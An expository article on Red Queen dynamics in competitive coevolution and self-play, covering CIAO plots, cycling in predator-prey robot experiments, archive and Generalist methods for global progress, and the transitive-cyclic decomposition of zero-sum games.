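# Red Queen dynamics in coevolutionary algorithms, artificial life and multi-agent self-play

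## What is the Red Queen effect, and how can progress be measured when the opponents change too?

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. The programmer starts with a population of random candidate solutions, encodes each one as a genotype (often a string of bits), and gives each a score, called its fitness. High scorers reproduce, with random mutations and often with parts swapped between two parents, while low scorers are discarded. The process then repeats with the new generation. Normally the scoring rule stays fixed for the whole run, so a score of 80 means the same in generation 200 as in generation 10, and rising scores mean that the candidates are getting better.

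Coevolution removes that fixed rule. Two populations evolve at once and are tested against each other, so an individual's fitness depends on which opponents it meets. For example, pursuers may chase evaders, or one population of game players may face another. Biologists also use "coevolution" for species that help each other, but here it always refers to competitors. Self-play is similar, except that a single learner trains against its current self or earlier copies of itself.

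*Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) explains the appeal of coevolving predators and prey. If randomly generated predators have to catch an expert prey, they all score zero, and selection cannot favor any of them. If the prey are beginners too, some predator will catch something in the first few generations, and the task then gets harder roughly as fast as the predators learn. The hope is that this leads to an arms race, in which each side keeps adapting to the other and both become more capable.

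In the Red Queen effect, each side's adaptation alters the other's fitness landscape, the relation between what a genotype does and the score it earns. When pursuers improve, evaders' scores drop even if the evaders have not changed, and when the evaders catch up, the scores drift back to where they were. Scores are therefore a poor measure of progress, since both sides can improve for hundreds of generations while their scores stay the same.

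The name comes from chapter two of Lewis Carroll's 1871 novel *Through the Looking-Glass, and What Alice Found There* (online text at The Victorian Web). Alice and the Red Queen run hand in hand until Alice is out of breath, then find they are still under the tree where they began. In the Queen's country, it takes "all the running YOU can do, to keep in the same place".

The biologist Leigh Van Valen used the Red Queen in 1973 to explain a puzzle in the fossil record. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, explains that within most groups Van Valen examined, a species' chance of dying out was about the same however long it had already existed. With a constant extinction rate λ, N(t) = N0·e^(−λt) of the N0 original species survive to time t, and half are gone after ln 2/λ. This was puzzling because older lineages should be safer if adaptations accumulate.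 Van Valen proposed that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which also evolve and so keep eroding any advantage it gains. Palaeontologists soon disputed the law, and Solé describes a rival "Court Jester" model, in which unpredictable changes in climate and geology dominate over long timescales. The dispute matters little for computer experiments, because the programmer can make the opponent the only thing that changes.

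A later review of the biology by Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues applies the Red Queen's name to two different processes. Directional selection keeps pushing traits the same way, while fluctuating selection pushes them back and forth. Average fitness stays flat in both, so we would expect a flat curve from a real arms race and also from two populations that change back and forth without making lasting progress.

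Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of how players can keep adapting to each other without improving overall. Paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper, so the strategies can't be ranked from worst to best. This property is called intransitivity. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) follows two populations that coevolve to play the game. If the first leans towards paper, the second does well by playing more scissors. That favours rock in the first population, then paper in the second, and so on. This repeated loss and rediscovery of the same strategies is called cycling. Each change improves results against the current opponent, but none produces a better player. The best either side can do is play each move a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

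### Two creatures and a cube

One of the best-known early experiments with competing populations involved simulated animals made of blocks. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows some of them on film, fighting for control of a green cube. Their bodies and movements evolved rather than being designed by hand. Each animal's genotype specified its blocks, the joints between them, and a small network of sensors and artificial neurons that drove the joints. The sensors included one kind of light detector for the cube and another for the opponent. The animals moved in a physics simulation with gravity, friction and collisions.

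The two contestants started on opposite sides of the cube, each behind a slanting plane that forced taller creatures to start further back. Otherwise a tall creature could win by falling over. After eight simulated seconds the program measured d, the distance from the nearest point of each creature's body to the centre of the cube, with a bonus for a creature that had wrapped itself around it. The scores were

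f1 = 1 + (d2 − d1)/(d1 + d2)

f2 = 1 + (d1 − d2)/(d1 + d2)

If the first creature finishes at distance 1 and the second at distance 3, the first scores 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 and the second 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The two fractions always cancel, so the average score in any contest is 1. If both creatures become twice as good at getting to the cube and finish at distances 0.5 and 1.5, their scores are still 1.5 and 0.5. Two creatures that never move and start equally far from the cube tie at 1.0 each, and so do two skilled creatures that end up equally close. The formula is a sensible way to pick winners within a generation, but it doesn't measure improvement that both sides share.

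Sims also had to decide which creatures should fight each other. With a single population of 300, the typical size, all-against-all pairing takes (300² − 300)/2 = 44,850 contests per generation, and the physics simulation made each contest slow to compute. Giving each creature one random opponent takes only 150 contests, but a creature's fitness then depends heavily on which opponent it gets. Sims mostly used a compromise that takes 299 contests, in which everyone fights the best individual of the previous generation. In runs with two species, each creature fought the other species' best. This is fair within a generation because all contestants face the same competent opponent, but it is less stable between generations because the new champion may fight in a completely different way from the old one.

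The best fifth survived each round, and their offspring replaced the rest. A run of 100 generations took about four hours on a 32-processor supercomputer, and results varied widely between runs. Some species found a decent way to the cube in 10 or 20 generations, while others took many generations to reach it at all. In one run, a species succeeded early and the other never learned to counter it. In others, the lead switched many times. Creatures learned to shove the opponent away, to knock the cube aside and follow it, or to sit on it. Some counter-strategies exploited a small weakness that the other side repaired within a few generations. Others defeated the old strategy permanently, so the losing species needed a new one to regain the lead.

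Some of this was probably an arms race, but the evidence is a description of what the creatures did. Sims acknowledged that coevolution by its nature provides no simple overall measure of success, and chose among the pairing schemes by judging subjectively which one gave the most interesting behaviour.

Sims later collected the best creatures from many runs and set them against each other, which was the closest thing to an independent test. A two-armed creature that batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other did best, narrowly ahead of a single arm that followed the cube using light sensors. A larger creature could walk away with the cube and beat some opponents by a wide margin, but it was slow to start and tended to lose to faster ones. Most of the creatures behaved in much the same way whatever the opponent did.

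In these matches, creatures faced strategies they had never met in their own evolution. The matches therefore test global progress, which is improvement against opponents in general. Historical progress is improvement only against opponents met earlier in the same run. A ranking of finished champions does not show whether a creature from generation 100 would have beaten the opponents of generation 50.

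### Pursuers, evaders and the CIAO plot

In *Tracking the Red Queen*, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller (1995) developed a way to measure progress when opponents also change. They coevolved 100 pursuers and 100 evaders, all controlled by neural networks, for 700 generations. Each pursuer was scored against the previous generation's elite (highest-scoring) evader, and each evader against the previous generation's elite pursuer. Cliff and Miller called this last-elite-opponent scoring. Much as in the contest over the cube, this scoring takes little computation and is fair within a generation, but it depends on a single opponent that may be gone in the next.

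The ordinary fitness curves from this run don't show whether either side improved. Pursuers scored about as well in generations 500 to 600 as in generations 50 to 100, which could mean that they learned nothing or that they learned a lot while the evaders kept up. Evaders' scores fell to about 70% of their starting level, which could mean that they got worse or that they improved more slowly than the pursuers.

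Simulations can save past individuals and test them again later, which biologists can rarely do. Cliff and Miller saved the elite of every generation and, after the run, made each one compete against the elite opponents of its own and all earlier generations. The pursuer of generation 300, for example, meets the evaders of generations 300, 299 and so on back to the start. Each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid called a CIAO plot (Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents), with the pursuer's generation along one side and the evader's along the other. Along each row, the pursuer stays the same and only the evader varies, so the cells can be compared with each other, unlike points on the fitness curve.

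A toy example shows how to read one. Suppose two populations, A and B, play rock-paper-scissors, and in every generation each elite plays whatever beats the other side's previous elite. Both start with rock, so both go on to paper, then scissors, then rock again. The results for A's elites are:

| | B1 (rock) | B2 (paper) | B3 (scissors) | B4 (rock) | B5 (paper) | B6 (scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
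| A1 (rock) | draw | | | | | |
| A2 (paper) | win | draw | | | | |
| A3 (scissors) | loss | win | draw | | | |
| A4 (rock) | draw | loss | win | draw | | |
| A5 (paper) | win | draw | loss | win | draw | |
| A6 (scissors) | loss | win | draw | loss | win | draw |

From generation 2 onwards, A wins every time against the last elite opponent, so that score alone would suggest flawless play. In the table, A beats the opponent from one generation back, loses to the one from two back, draws with the one from three back, and wins again at four. In a shaded plot, these results form repeating stripes parallel to the diagonal, which is the ideal picture of cycling.

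When progress is continuous, each elite beats its ancestral opponents, and beats older ones by more than recent ones, so the shading changes smoothly with distance from the diagonal.

Cliff and Miller also considered a population with limited evolutionary memory. Its elites can deal with the opponents of, say, the last 20 generations, but have lost whatever their ancestors knew about older ones. The plot then has a single band of wins along the diagonal and poor results everywhere behind it. What separates this from cycling is whether the wins come back. Under cycling they do, because the opponents of a full cycle ago were using the strategy that the current elite is adapted to beat. Under limited memory there is no reason why they should. (The caption to Cliff and Miller's idealized plots seems to have these two labels the wrong way round. Their reasoning supports the reading given here,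 and so does Cartlidge and Bullock's account of cycling as repeated diagonal bands.)

The real plots showed improvement between about generation 220 and generation 300, with relative stasis before and after. This progress was not visible in the fitness curves, which stayed level, but it lasted for only about eighty of the 700 generations, or a ninth of the run.

Filling in both plots, pursuers against earlier evaders and evaders against earlier pursuers, requires every elite of one kind to meet every elite of the other, which takes 700² = 490,000 contests. The run itself needed 2 × 100 × 700 = 140,000, so the measurement took three and a half times as many contests as the run. The ratio rises in longer runs because the number of contests in the grid grows with the square of the number of generations. Nolfi and Floreano's Master Tournament, which tests each elite against later opponents as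 well as earlier ones, uses the same full grid. Cliff and Miller also proposed genetic measures that need no contests. These include ancestral Hamming maps, which count the bits that differ between an elite's genotype and those of its ancestors, and consensus distances, which measure how far individuals stray from their population's typical genotype. These measures detect change but can't determine whether it was an improvement.

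### Tartan

By 2004, CIAO plots had become a standard tool. Cartlidge and Bullock searched the literature and found 22 published examples. Eight had the smooth gradation associated with progress, and four were more or less uniform. The other ten were what they call tartan, an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had the regular diagonal stripes that are supposed to identify cycling.

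Some researchers had taken a tartan plot as evidence of cycling. To test this, Cartlidge and Bullock coevolved players of rock-paper-scissors, a game in which cycling is about as likely as it can be. In their first study, a genotype was three numbers, the probabilities of playing each move. Two populations of 20 completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the expected stripes appeared, faintly in the raw plot and clearly after image processing. In the second study, they kept the game but made the genotype a small machine that chooses each move based on the opponent's last one. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan.

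The irregularity came from the way mutations affected play. With the simple genotype, a small mutation made a small change in play, so an answer to the opponent's latest move was always close by. With the machines, a mutation usually changed either nothing or a great deal, and a population could wait a long time for the right one. At generation 23, for instance, one side's elite played rock against the other's paper, and the losing side did not find scissors until generation 37. In between, the populations were disengaged, meaning one side beat the other so thoroughly that scores no longer distinguished good losers from bad ones, and selection had almost nothing to act on. Any hard problem is likely to have similar waits of unpredictable length, so regular stripes should be rare even where cycling is common.

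In the third study, Cartlidge and Bullock kept the machines but switched off selection, so that every individual had the same chance of reproducing however it played. The strategies drifted without adapting to each other, yet the plot was again tartan and not obviously different from the one produced by real cycling.

Examining the strategies themselves did separate the two cases. In the cycling run, whenever one population's elite came to favour rock, the other's later turned to paper. The pattern was loose, since paper appeared without rock before it on two of eight occasions, but it vanished under drift. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore recommend using CIAO plots only alongside an analysis specific to the problem. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when strategies are less easily identified than the three moves in rock-paper-scissors. With two neural networks chasing each other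 around a plane, for example, somebody first has to decide what counts as the same strategy.

Even a plot with a smooth gradient is limited evidence of progress, because all the opponents in it come from one run. Pursuers might beat every evader in their own history and still be helpless against an evader that evolved in another run. Cliff and Miller reported in 1996 that their method produced good pursuers and good evaders, but that both were "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies". Nolfi and Floreano, who quote the remark, take it to mean that the agents made no progress towards more general skills. They add that there are too few published data to tell whether the populations had been cycling through the same strategies.

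## Do competing populations keep improving, or do they go round in circles?

Nolfi and Floreano studied cycling in a game simple enough for them to name the strategies. A predator robot chases a prey robot around a square arena 47 cm across. Both are Kheperas, miniature wheeled robots with eight infrared sensors that detect objects a few centimetres away. The predator also has a camera with a 36-degree field of view, in which the prey appears as a black spot against white walls. The prey has no camera, but its top speed is 160 mm a second, twice the predator's. If the predator touches the prey within 500 time steps, or about 50 seconds, it scores 1 and the prey scores 0. Otherwise the prey scores 1 and the predator 0.

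Nolfi and Floreano evolved two populations of 100 robots for 100 generations, and ran the experiment ten times from different random starts. In each robot, a small neural network connected the sensors to the two wheels, and evolution set the strengths of the connections. Each robot competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations, whereas Sims mostly used only the latest champion, as did Cliff and Miller. The best 20 robots in each population then had five mutated offspring each.

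The results they report come from simulation. They repeated only the basic experiment on real robots and saw no significant difference in performance or in the course of coevolution, although some strategies never appeared in the real arena, where noise eliminated the less robust ones. Real hardware also gave the prey an unplanned advantage. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada explain in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots* that the predator's camera refreshed more slowly in dim light. The prey exploited this in early trials, so the experimenters hung a lamp over the arena.

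To measure progress, Nolfi and Floreano used a Master Tournament, in which the best robot of each generation plays one match against the best opponent from each of the 100 generations, so its score runs from 0 to 100. In an arms race, both populations' scores should rise over the generations, but averaged over the ten runs, neither did. In individual runs, scores sometimes rose for a while and then suddenly dropped. Because this happened at different times in different runs, the average stayed flat. Even in the best run, predators beat prey from earlier generations about as often as they beat prey from later ones.

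### Four strategies in a ring

The best predators used two kinds of strategy. Some chased the prey. Others waited, keeping the prey in view but staying in roughly the same place and attacking only when it came into a good position. The prey also had two. Some hid, sitting still beside a wall and bolting if their sensors picked up the predator, while others fled, driving fast around the arena the whole time. Each strategy beats one of the other side's and loses to the other:

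- Chasing beats hiding, because the prey has no sensors at its rear left and rear right, and a predator coming from there arrives unnoticed.
- Fleeing beats chasing, because the prey is twice as fast.
- Waiting beats fleeing, because prey that races around the arena is likely to come within reach.
- Hiding beats waiting, because neither robot approaches the other and time runs out.

Once the prey hide, chasing works again and the cycle can restart. In the best run, the prey started fleeing at generation 21, stopped at generation 36, and returned to it at generations 58 and 98. The predators started waiting at generation 10, switched to chasing at generation 38, and went back to waiting at generation 57.

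Part of this fits the ring well. The prey stopped fleeing at about generation 36, while the predators were waiting, and the predators switched to chasing two generations later. The start fits badly, because the prey began fleeing when the predators had already been waiting for 11 generations, and fleeing should have been the wrong choice against waiting predators. Nolfi and Floreano acknowledge that the diagram simplifies the process. Each label covers many similar strategies, which win only with some probability, and a population usually contains several of them at once. When the researchers plotted the robots by average speed and distance from the opponent, the prey formed two clear groups, but the predators ranged continuously from chasing to waiting.

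The prey also found a combination of hiding and fleeing. They moved in circles until they detected the predator, then raced off. In principle this could beat both kinds of predator, but gaps in the prey's sensors sometimes made them react too late.

### Attempts to stop the cycling

The first remedy, the Hall of Fame, came from Rosin and Belew (1997), who had tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. It saves the best individual of every generation and uses these past champions as opponents. Nolfi and Floreano changed only the choice of opponents, drawing ten at random from all earlier generations instead of taking the last ten. Master Tournament scores rose steadily in both populations and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but mostly kept to one and refined it.

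This test favours the Hall of Fame robots, because it pits them against the same past champions they trained against. Nolfi and Floreano therefore also matched the best robots from the ten ordinary runs against the best from the ten Hall of Fame runs. The Hall of Fame robots tended to be better, but by less than in the Master Tournament, and results varied widely between runs.

Nolfi and Floreano then gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and went back to ordinary coevolution. This time, Master Tournament scores rose in both populations, even though the prey usually won. They argue that prey with poor sensors soon reach the limit of what one strategy can do and have to switch to another, while prey that can see the predator coming can keep getting better at escaping.

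Adding the Hall of Fame to this set-up raised Master Tournament scores further, especially for the prey. But when robots from the two methods competed against each other, those from ordinary coevolution tended to do better in three of the four comparisons, again with wide variation between runs. One likely reason is that recent opponents make up a shrinking share of the archive. By generation 100, ten opponents drawn at random include on average only one from the last ten generations, so robots are under little pressure to counter the other side's newest strategies.

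Varied surroundings helped less. The prey again had no cameras, and each robot competed in five arenas of different sizes and shapes, three of them with obstacles. Avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden change of strategy that sacrifices this skill should rarely help. Scores rose significantly in some runs, but the average rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations.

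Nolfi and Floreano compared different forms of coevolution, and also tested whether evolving both sides was worthwhile at all. They took the best coevolved robots from each experiment, stopped them evolving, and evolved a new population from scratch against each one. Within 100 generations, the new robots could beat every coevolved robot almost every time, including the champions whose Master Tournament scores had risen steadily.

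The experimenters then made the task harder by replacing the cameras with a lamp and light sensors on each robot, so that each could roughly sense the other's distance and direction, and by putting 13 obstacles in a larger arena. Most of the coevolved prey now let the predator come within about 10 cm before escaping, which drew the predator into a chase it had little chance of winning. Predators evolved from scratch against the best of these prey failed in 8 of 10 runs, catching the prey less than 15% of the time, because almost all of them scored zero at the start. Coevolved predators caught the best coevolved prey at least 25% of the time in 9 of 10 runs. Coevolution gave the prey no such advantage, since prey evolved from scratch became very good at escaping the best coevolved predators.

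### Is cycling a failure?

Nolfi and Floreano argue that competing populations may cycle through strategies instead of steadily improving. In most of their experiments, evolution easily found a simple specialist that could beat any given champion, however many other opponents that champion could handle. They suggest that in some games, either no strategy beats every opponent or evolution has almost no chance of finding one. If so, the best a population can do is adopt whatever works against the current opponent and be ready to change again. They predict that selection will then favour lineages that can switch quickly, so cycles should get shorter. Eventually, robots that can change strategy within their own lifetime might take over. They present this as a hypothesis, which the experiments described here did not test.

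There is good evidence that most champions had a weakness. However, a strategy that loses to one specialist can still be far better than its ancestors against opponents in general, so populations may still have plenty of room to improve in a game without a perfect strategy. The camera experiment also showed that changing the sensors can turn cycling into progress, so a cycle in one set-up may only reflect what those particular robots can do.

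A predator can also deal with the ring without responding to its opponent, by tossing a coin before every match to decide whether to chase or wait. If each strategy always beats the one it is supposed to beat, this predator will catch half of all prey whether they hide or flee, so the prey can't reduce the catch by adapting. A cycling population might also win half its matches over a full cycle, but it loses nearly all of them whenever the other side is a step ahead.

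### Local, historical and global progress

The Hall of Fame result with the camera seems paradoxical because robots that improved more against opponents from their own run tended to be weaker against outsiders. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, explains it by distinguishing local, historical and global progress. All three are measured by testing new individuals and their ancestors against the same opponents, and they differ only in who those opponents are. For local progress, they are the current opponents.

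Selection directly produces only local progress, which is improvement against current opponents. An archive extends this to historical progress by adding past opponents to the current competition. No method can guarantee global progress in the same way, because that would require testing against opponents nobody has found yet.

Suppose an archive contains ten opponents, of which A beats eight and B beats six. Selection keeps A. But if A beats only 30% of all possible opponents and B beats 70%, the population has lost the better strategy. Miconi cites a proof by Sevan Ficici that this problem can persist even if the archive never discards anything. When "better" means a higher average score, a run with perfect historical progress can still move away from the best strategy, possibly until it has tried every strategy.

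The Master Tournament has the same limitation as a CIAO plot, because even the later opponents in it come from the same run. In *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009), Miconi compares relying on such tests to the machine learning mistake of testing a system on its own training data.

A better check is to test champions against opponents from other runs. Miconi and Channon did this in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, using block creatures that competed for a cube, much like Sims's. They took every tenth champion from two runs of 500 generations, each with two populations. In one population, several champions beat every sampled opponent from their own run, but against the 150 champions of the other three populations, some of these won almost every contest and others did much worse. Another population also had champions that beat every sampled opponent from their own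 run, yet it did worse overall than a population that had no such champions.

One of these runs also shows how a population can lose a good strategy by adapting to its current opponent. At about generation 110, one population had a champion that could beat every opponent sampled from the other population over the whole run. By about generation 120, a creature that did even better against the current opponent had replaced it. The other population then found a counter-strategy that beat the new champion but would have lost to the old one.

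### Progress over longer runs

Machine learning researchers usually guard against overfitting, meaning improvement on the training data alone, by holding some data back for testing. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, applied this idea to opponents. Their Generalist algorithm keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and the two sides take turns to evolve. On the predators' turn, ten of them evolve for 100 generations against ten of the prey. To vary these opponents, the program groups the prey by how they fare against each predator and picks the strongest from each group. It then tests the ten evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey, and keeps the best 80. A predator that has improved against its ten training opponents but got worse against the other 70 is therefore likely to be dropped.

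Simione and Nolfi ran this five times for 150,000 generations, compared with 100 generations in the 1998 experiments. They used simulated robots in a larger arena and made the prey only slightly faster than the predators. Scores now depended on when the predator caught the prey. A predator that catches its prey a quarter of the way through the match scores 0.75, and the prey scores 0.25.

The final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own generation and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. Simione and Nolfi also found signs of global progress. They tested earlier robots against opponents from generation 150,000, which those robots had never met. Predators improved significantly up to generation 80,000 and prey up to generation 120,000. The robots'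 movements also became more complex, as measured by how much their speed and turning changed from moment to moment.

Simione and Nolfi also ran a version in which all 80 robots on each side evolved against all 80 opponents, with none held back. They found neither historical nor global progress, even though each robot trained against eight times as many opponents. Another version kept the held-back opponents but chose training opponents and survivors by simple average scores. Its progress lasted about as long, but its robots were weaker. Adding an obstacle to the arena made little difference to progress in any version, so the results don't support the earlier idea that richer surroundings help.

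Opponents from generation 150,000 come from the same run, so they only partly test global progress. The comparison between methods is more convincing because it uses opponents from separate runs. Robots from the full Generalist method scored significantly better against opponents from either of the other versions than against opponents from their own.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared a revised Generalist method with three methods that use archives in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. The first, Archive, is essentially the Hall of Fame method. Maxsolve* limits the archive to 25,000 opponents and removes those that do no better than another member against opponents from any stage of the run. Archive* evolves ten populations on each side that share an archive, which makes the opponents more varied. Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps, so none had the advantage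 of more computation.

Nolfi and Pagliuca found that all four methods made progress overall, but only the Generalist method did so continuously. They divided each run into ten phases and tested robots from each phase against opponents from all the others. With every method, later robots mostly did better than earlier ones, including against opponents from later phases. With the three archive methods, however, robots sometimes got worse from one phase to the next before improving again, while the Generalist robots improved in every phase. This explains why the abstract says that all four methods lead to global progress in the long term, but that only the Generalist method can produce it during evolution.

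Nolfi and Pagliuca also matched the champion predators from all 40 runs against the champion prey from all 40. The average scores were:

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist champions were significantly better than all the others, and Archive* was significantly better than Archive. The difference between Maxsolve* and Archive could be due to chance. Most of the opponents came from other runs, so these results are stronger evidence about global progress than any Master Tournament. They cover only one kind of contest, and Nolfi and Pagliuca leave open whether the ranking would hold in others.

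Even the Generalist champions had weaknesses. One predator that was effective against most prey would spin on the spot when a particular prey oscillated. This fits the suggestion from 1998 that no strategy in this game beats every opponent. But the Generalist populations kept improving, so evolution can do better than cycling even without a perfect strategy.

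## When does beating the latest opponent make an agent stronger overall?

Some of the robot populations cycled, while others kept improving. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows mathematically when beating one opponent means an agent will also beat others.

They describe a game as a function φ(v, w) of two agents, which is positive if v wins, negative if v loses and zero for a tie. An agent here is a complete player, such as a neural network with particular weights. The function is antisymmetric, meaning φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v), so one agent's gain is the other's loss. For example, if v beats w 70% of the time, we can set φ(v, w) = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and φ(w, v) = −0.2.

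### Ratings and cycles

In a transitive game, every agent has a rating f, and the result of v playing w is the difference in their ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). An agent that improves against one opponent therefore improves by the same amount against all of them, so it could train against any fixed opponent.

Win rates level off near 100%, so the choice of opponent matters. In the Elo system used in chess, a player with a rating lead of d wins with a probability given by a formula such as 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Between equals, gaining one point raises an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If the agent is already eight points ahead, the same gain raises it from 99.97% to 99.99%, which is too little to learn from. Self-play, like coevolution, avoids this because the opponent improves along with the learner. As long as a single rating determines who is favoured, an agent that beats the latest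 opponent also beats all the earlier ones.

In a cyclic game, each agent's wins and losses average to zero over all possible opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. If each agent's rating is its average result, the transitive part is the difference between two agents' ratings, and the cyclic part is what remains when that difference is subtracted from their actual result. Every win is another agent's loss, so the ratings average zero, and an agent's average rating advantage equals its average result. The remainder therefore averages zero for every agent, which makes it cyclic.

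Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 by 4, agent 2 beats agent 3 by 4, and agent 3 beats agent 1 by 1:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

From the ratings alone, agent 1 should beat agent 2 by 1 and agent 3 by 2, and agent 2 should beat agent 3 by 1. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a game of rock-paper-scissors in which every win is worth 3. Agent 3 has the lowest rating but beats agent 1, which has the highest, because its cyclic advantage of 3 is larger than the ratings gap of 2.

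No single agent is best here, but there is a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of agents that no agent beats on average. It uses agents 1 and 3 four-ninths of the time each and agent 2 one-ninth, so the lowest-rated agent appears as often as the highest-rated one. Against this mixture, agent 1 averages 4 × 1/9 − 1 × 4/9 = 0, and the other two also average zero.

The ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the decomposition to language-model training, proves that a game has only one decomposition for a given set of agent weights. Changing the weights changes the decomposition. If we add a second copy of agent 1, the ratings become 0.75, −1 and −0.5, so agent 3 overtakes agent 2 even though no agent plays differently. The equilibrium is more stable, since the two copies divide agent 1's four-ninths share between them.

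A cyclic part doesn't prove a cycle exists, either. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 1. The ratings are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which predict that A beats C by 4/3 instead of 1, so there is a cyclic remainder even though the agents have a clear order. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proposes a different decomposition, designed to predict the winner rather than the margin.

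### Self-play on a disc

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple example, the disc game, to show how self-play fails. Each agent is a point on a disc, and the outcome when v plays w is φ(v, w) = v1w2 − v2w1. For two points on the edge of a disc of radius 1, this is the sine of the angle from v to w, so the agent that is further clockwise (by less than half a turn) wins. The agent at the centre ties with everyone.

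Suppose self-play turns the agent 30 degrees clockwise at each step:

| Step | Result against predecessor | Result against original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0 (it is the original) |

The agent beats its predecessor by the same margin at every step, yet by step 9 it loses to the original by the largest possible margin, and at step 12 it is back where it started. Up to step 5, each new agent beats all the earlier ones, so the results of a Master Tournament that stopped there would misleadingly look like a perfect arms race.

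*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) shows that groups of similar agents tend towards a perfect hierarchy if results change smoothly as the agents change and the agents can still improve in some direction. Nearly all the agents that self-play compares are similar, so it can find a clear order at every step and still cycle over many steps.

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) show in *Disc Game Dynamics* that any symmetric zero-sum game with finitely many strategies is a sum of disc games. The three-agent example needs only one disc game, with the agents at (1, 0), (0, 4) and (−1, −1). The average of these points, using the equilibrium weights, is the centre, (0, 0).

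Lechon-Alonso and colleagues also analyse the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in which strategies that do better than average become more common. If the equilibrium uses every strategy, the population keeps circling it without settling, but the population's long-run average approaches an equilibrium. This is one reason training against a mixture of past agents can work when training against the latest one fails.

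### Measuring a population instead of an agent

Since there may be no best agent, Balduzzi and colleagues judge whole populations. They record all match results in a table with one row per agent. The population's gamescape is the shape formed by these rows and all their weighted averages. It is a line for a transitive game and a triangle for rock-paper-scissors. An extra copy of scissors adds a row to the table but doesn't change the triangle.

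Relative population performance is the average result when two players each choose agents from their own population, using the mixture that does best when the other player also chooses well. In the three-agent example, a player with only agent 1 scores −1 against a player with agents 2 and 3, who would always choose agent 3. Adding members to a population never lowers its score, because the player can leave them out of the mixture.

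Two populations can tie on this measure and still differ in how much they can win by against other opponents. In the disc game, for example, one population could be rock, paper and scissors agents at the edge of the disc, and the other the same three agents halfway to the centre. Each population can force a tie by playing its three agents equally often, so their relative performance is zero. But against an opponent that always plays the outer rock, the outer paper wins by 0.87 and the inner paper by 0.43.

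Effective diversity measures this difference. It is the sum of p_i × p_j × φ(i, j) over all pairs in which i beats j, where p_i is agent i's share of the Nash equilibrium. It is 0.29 for the outer set and 0.07 for the inner one. If one agent beats all the others, effective diversity is zero, even if the others lose in many different ways.

### Training on strengths or weaknesses

Nash response, which extends an older method called double oracle, builds a population in three steps:

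1. Play all the agents against each other and find the Nash equilibrium of the results.
2. Train a new agent to beat that mixture.
3. Add it to the population and repeat.

In a transitive game, the equilibrium consists of the best agent alone, so Nash response is the same as self-play. In the disc game, Nash response stops once the population surrounds the centre, because no agent can beat a mixture that is equivalent to the centre. The population then contains a mixture that does not lose on average to any opponent, but its agents may have learned little about exploiting weak opponents.

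Balduzzi and colleagues introduced rectified Nash response. Each agent in the equilibrium trains a successor, but only against the members it beats or ties with, and each of these opponents is weighted by its share of the equilibrium. They say this encourages agents to "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses".

The disc game shows why an agent might train against opponents it beats and ignore those that beat it. Suppose rock is at (0.5, 0), scissors at (−0.25, 0.43) and paper at (−0.25, −0.43), so that each win is worth 0.22. An agent improves fastest against an opponent at (w1, w2) by moving in the direction (w2, −w1), whatever its own position. If rock trains against scissors, which it beats, a step of 0.4 times this direction moves it outwards to (0.67, 0.10). The same step against paper, which beats it, moves it inwards to (0.33, 0.10). If all three agents take this step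 against the opponent they beat, the triangle widens and each win is worth 0.40, compared with 0.10 if they all train against the opponent that beats them, which shrinks the triangle.

Training on weaknesses helps rock against the old paper, to which it now loses by 0.12 instead of 0.22. But it also beats the old scissors by less, 0.17 instead of 0.22. Repeated steps of this kind take all three agents to the centre, where they tie with everyone. That is good enough if the goal is only to avoid losing, but a wider triangle is useful against opponents who make mistakes.

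### Blotto and Lotto

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the algorithms on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Strategies can form a cycle: (5, 5, 0) beats (1, 4, 5), which beats (6, 0, 4), which beats (5, 5, 0). In Differentiable Lotto, players place servers on a plane to attract nine randomly placed customers, who mostly go to the nearest servers. The payoff changes smoothly as the servers move, so agents can learn by following the gradient.

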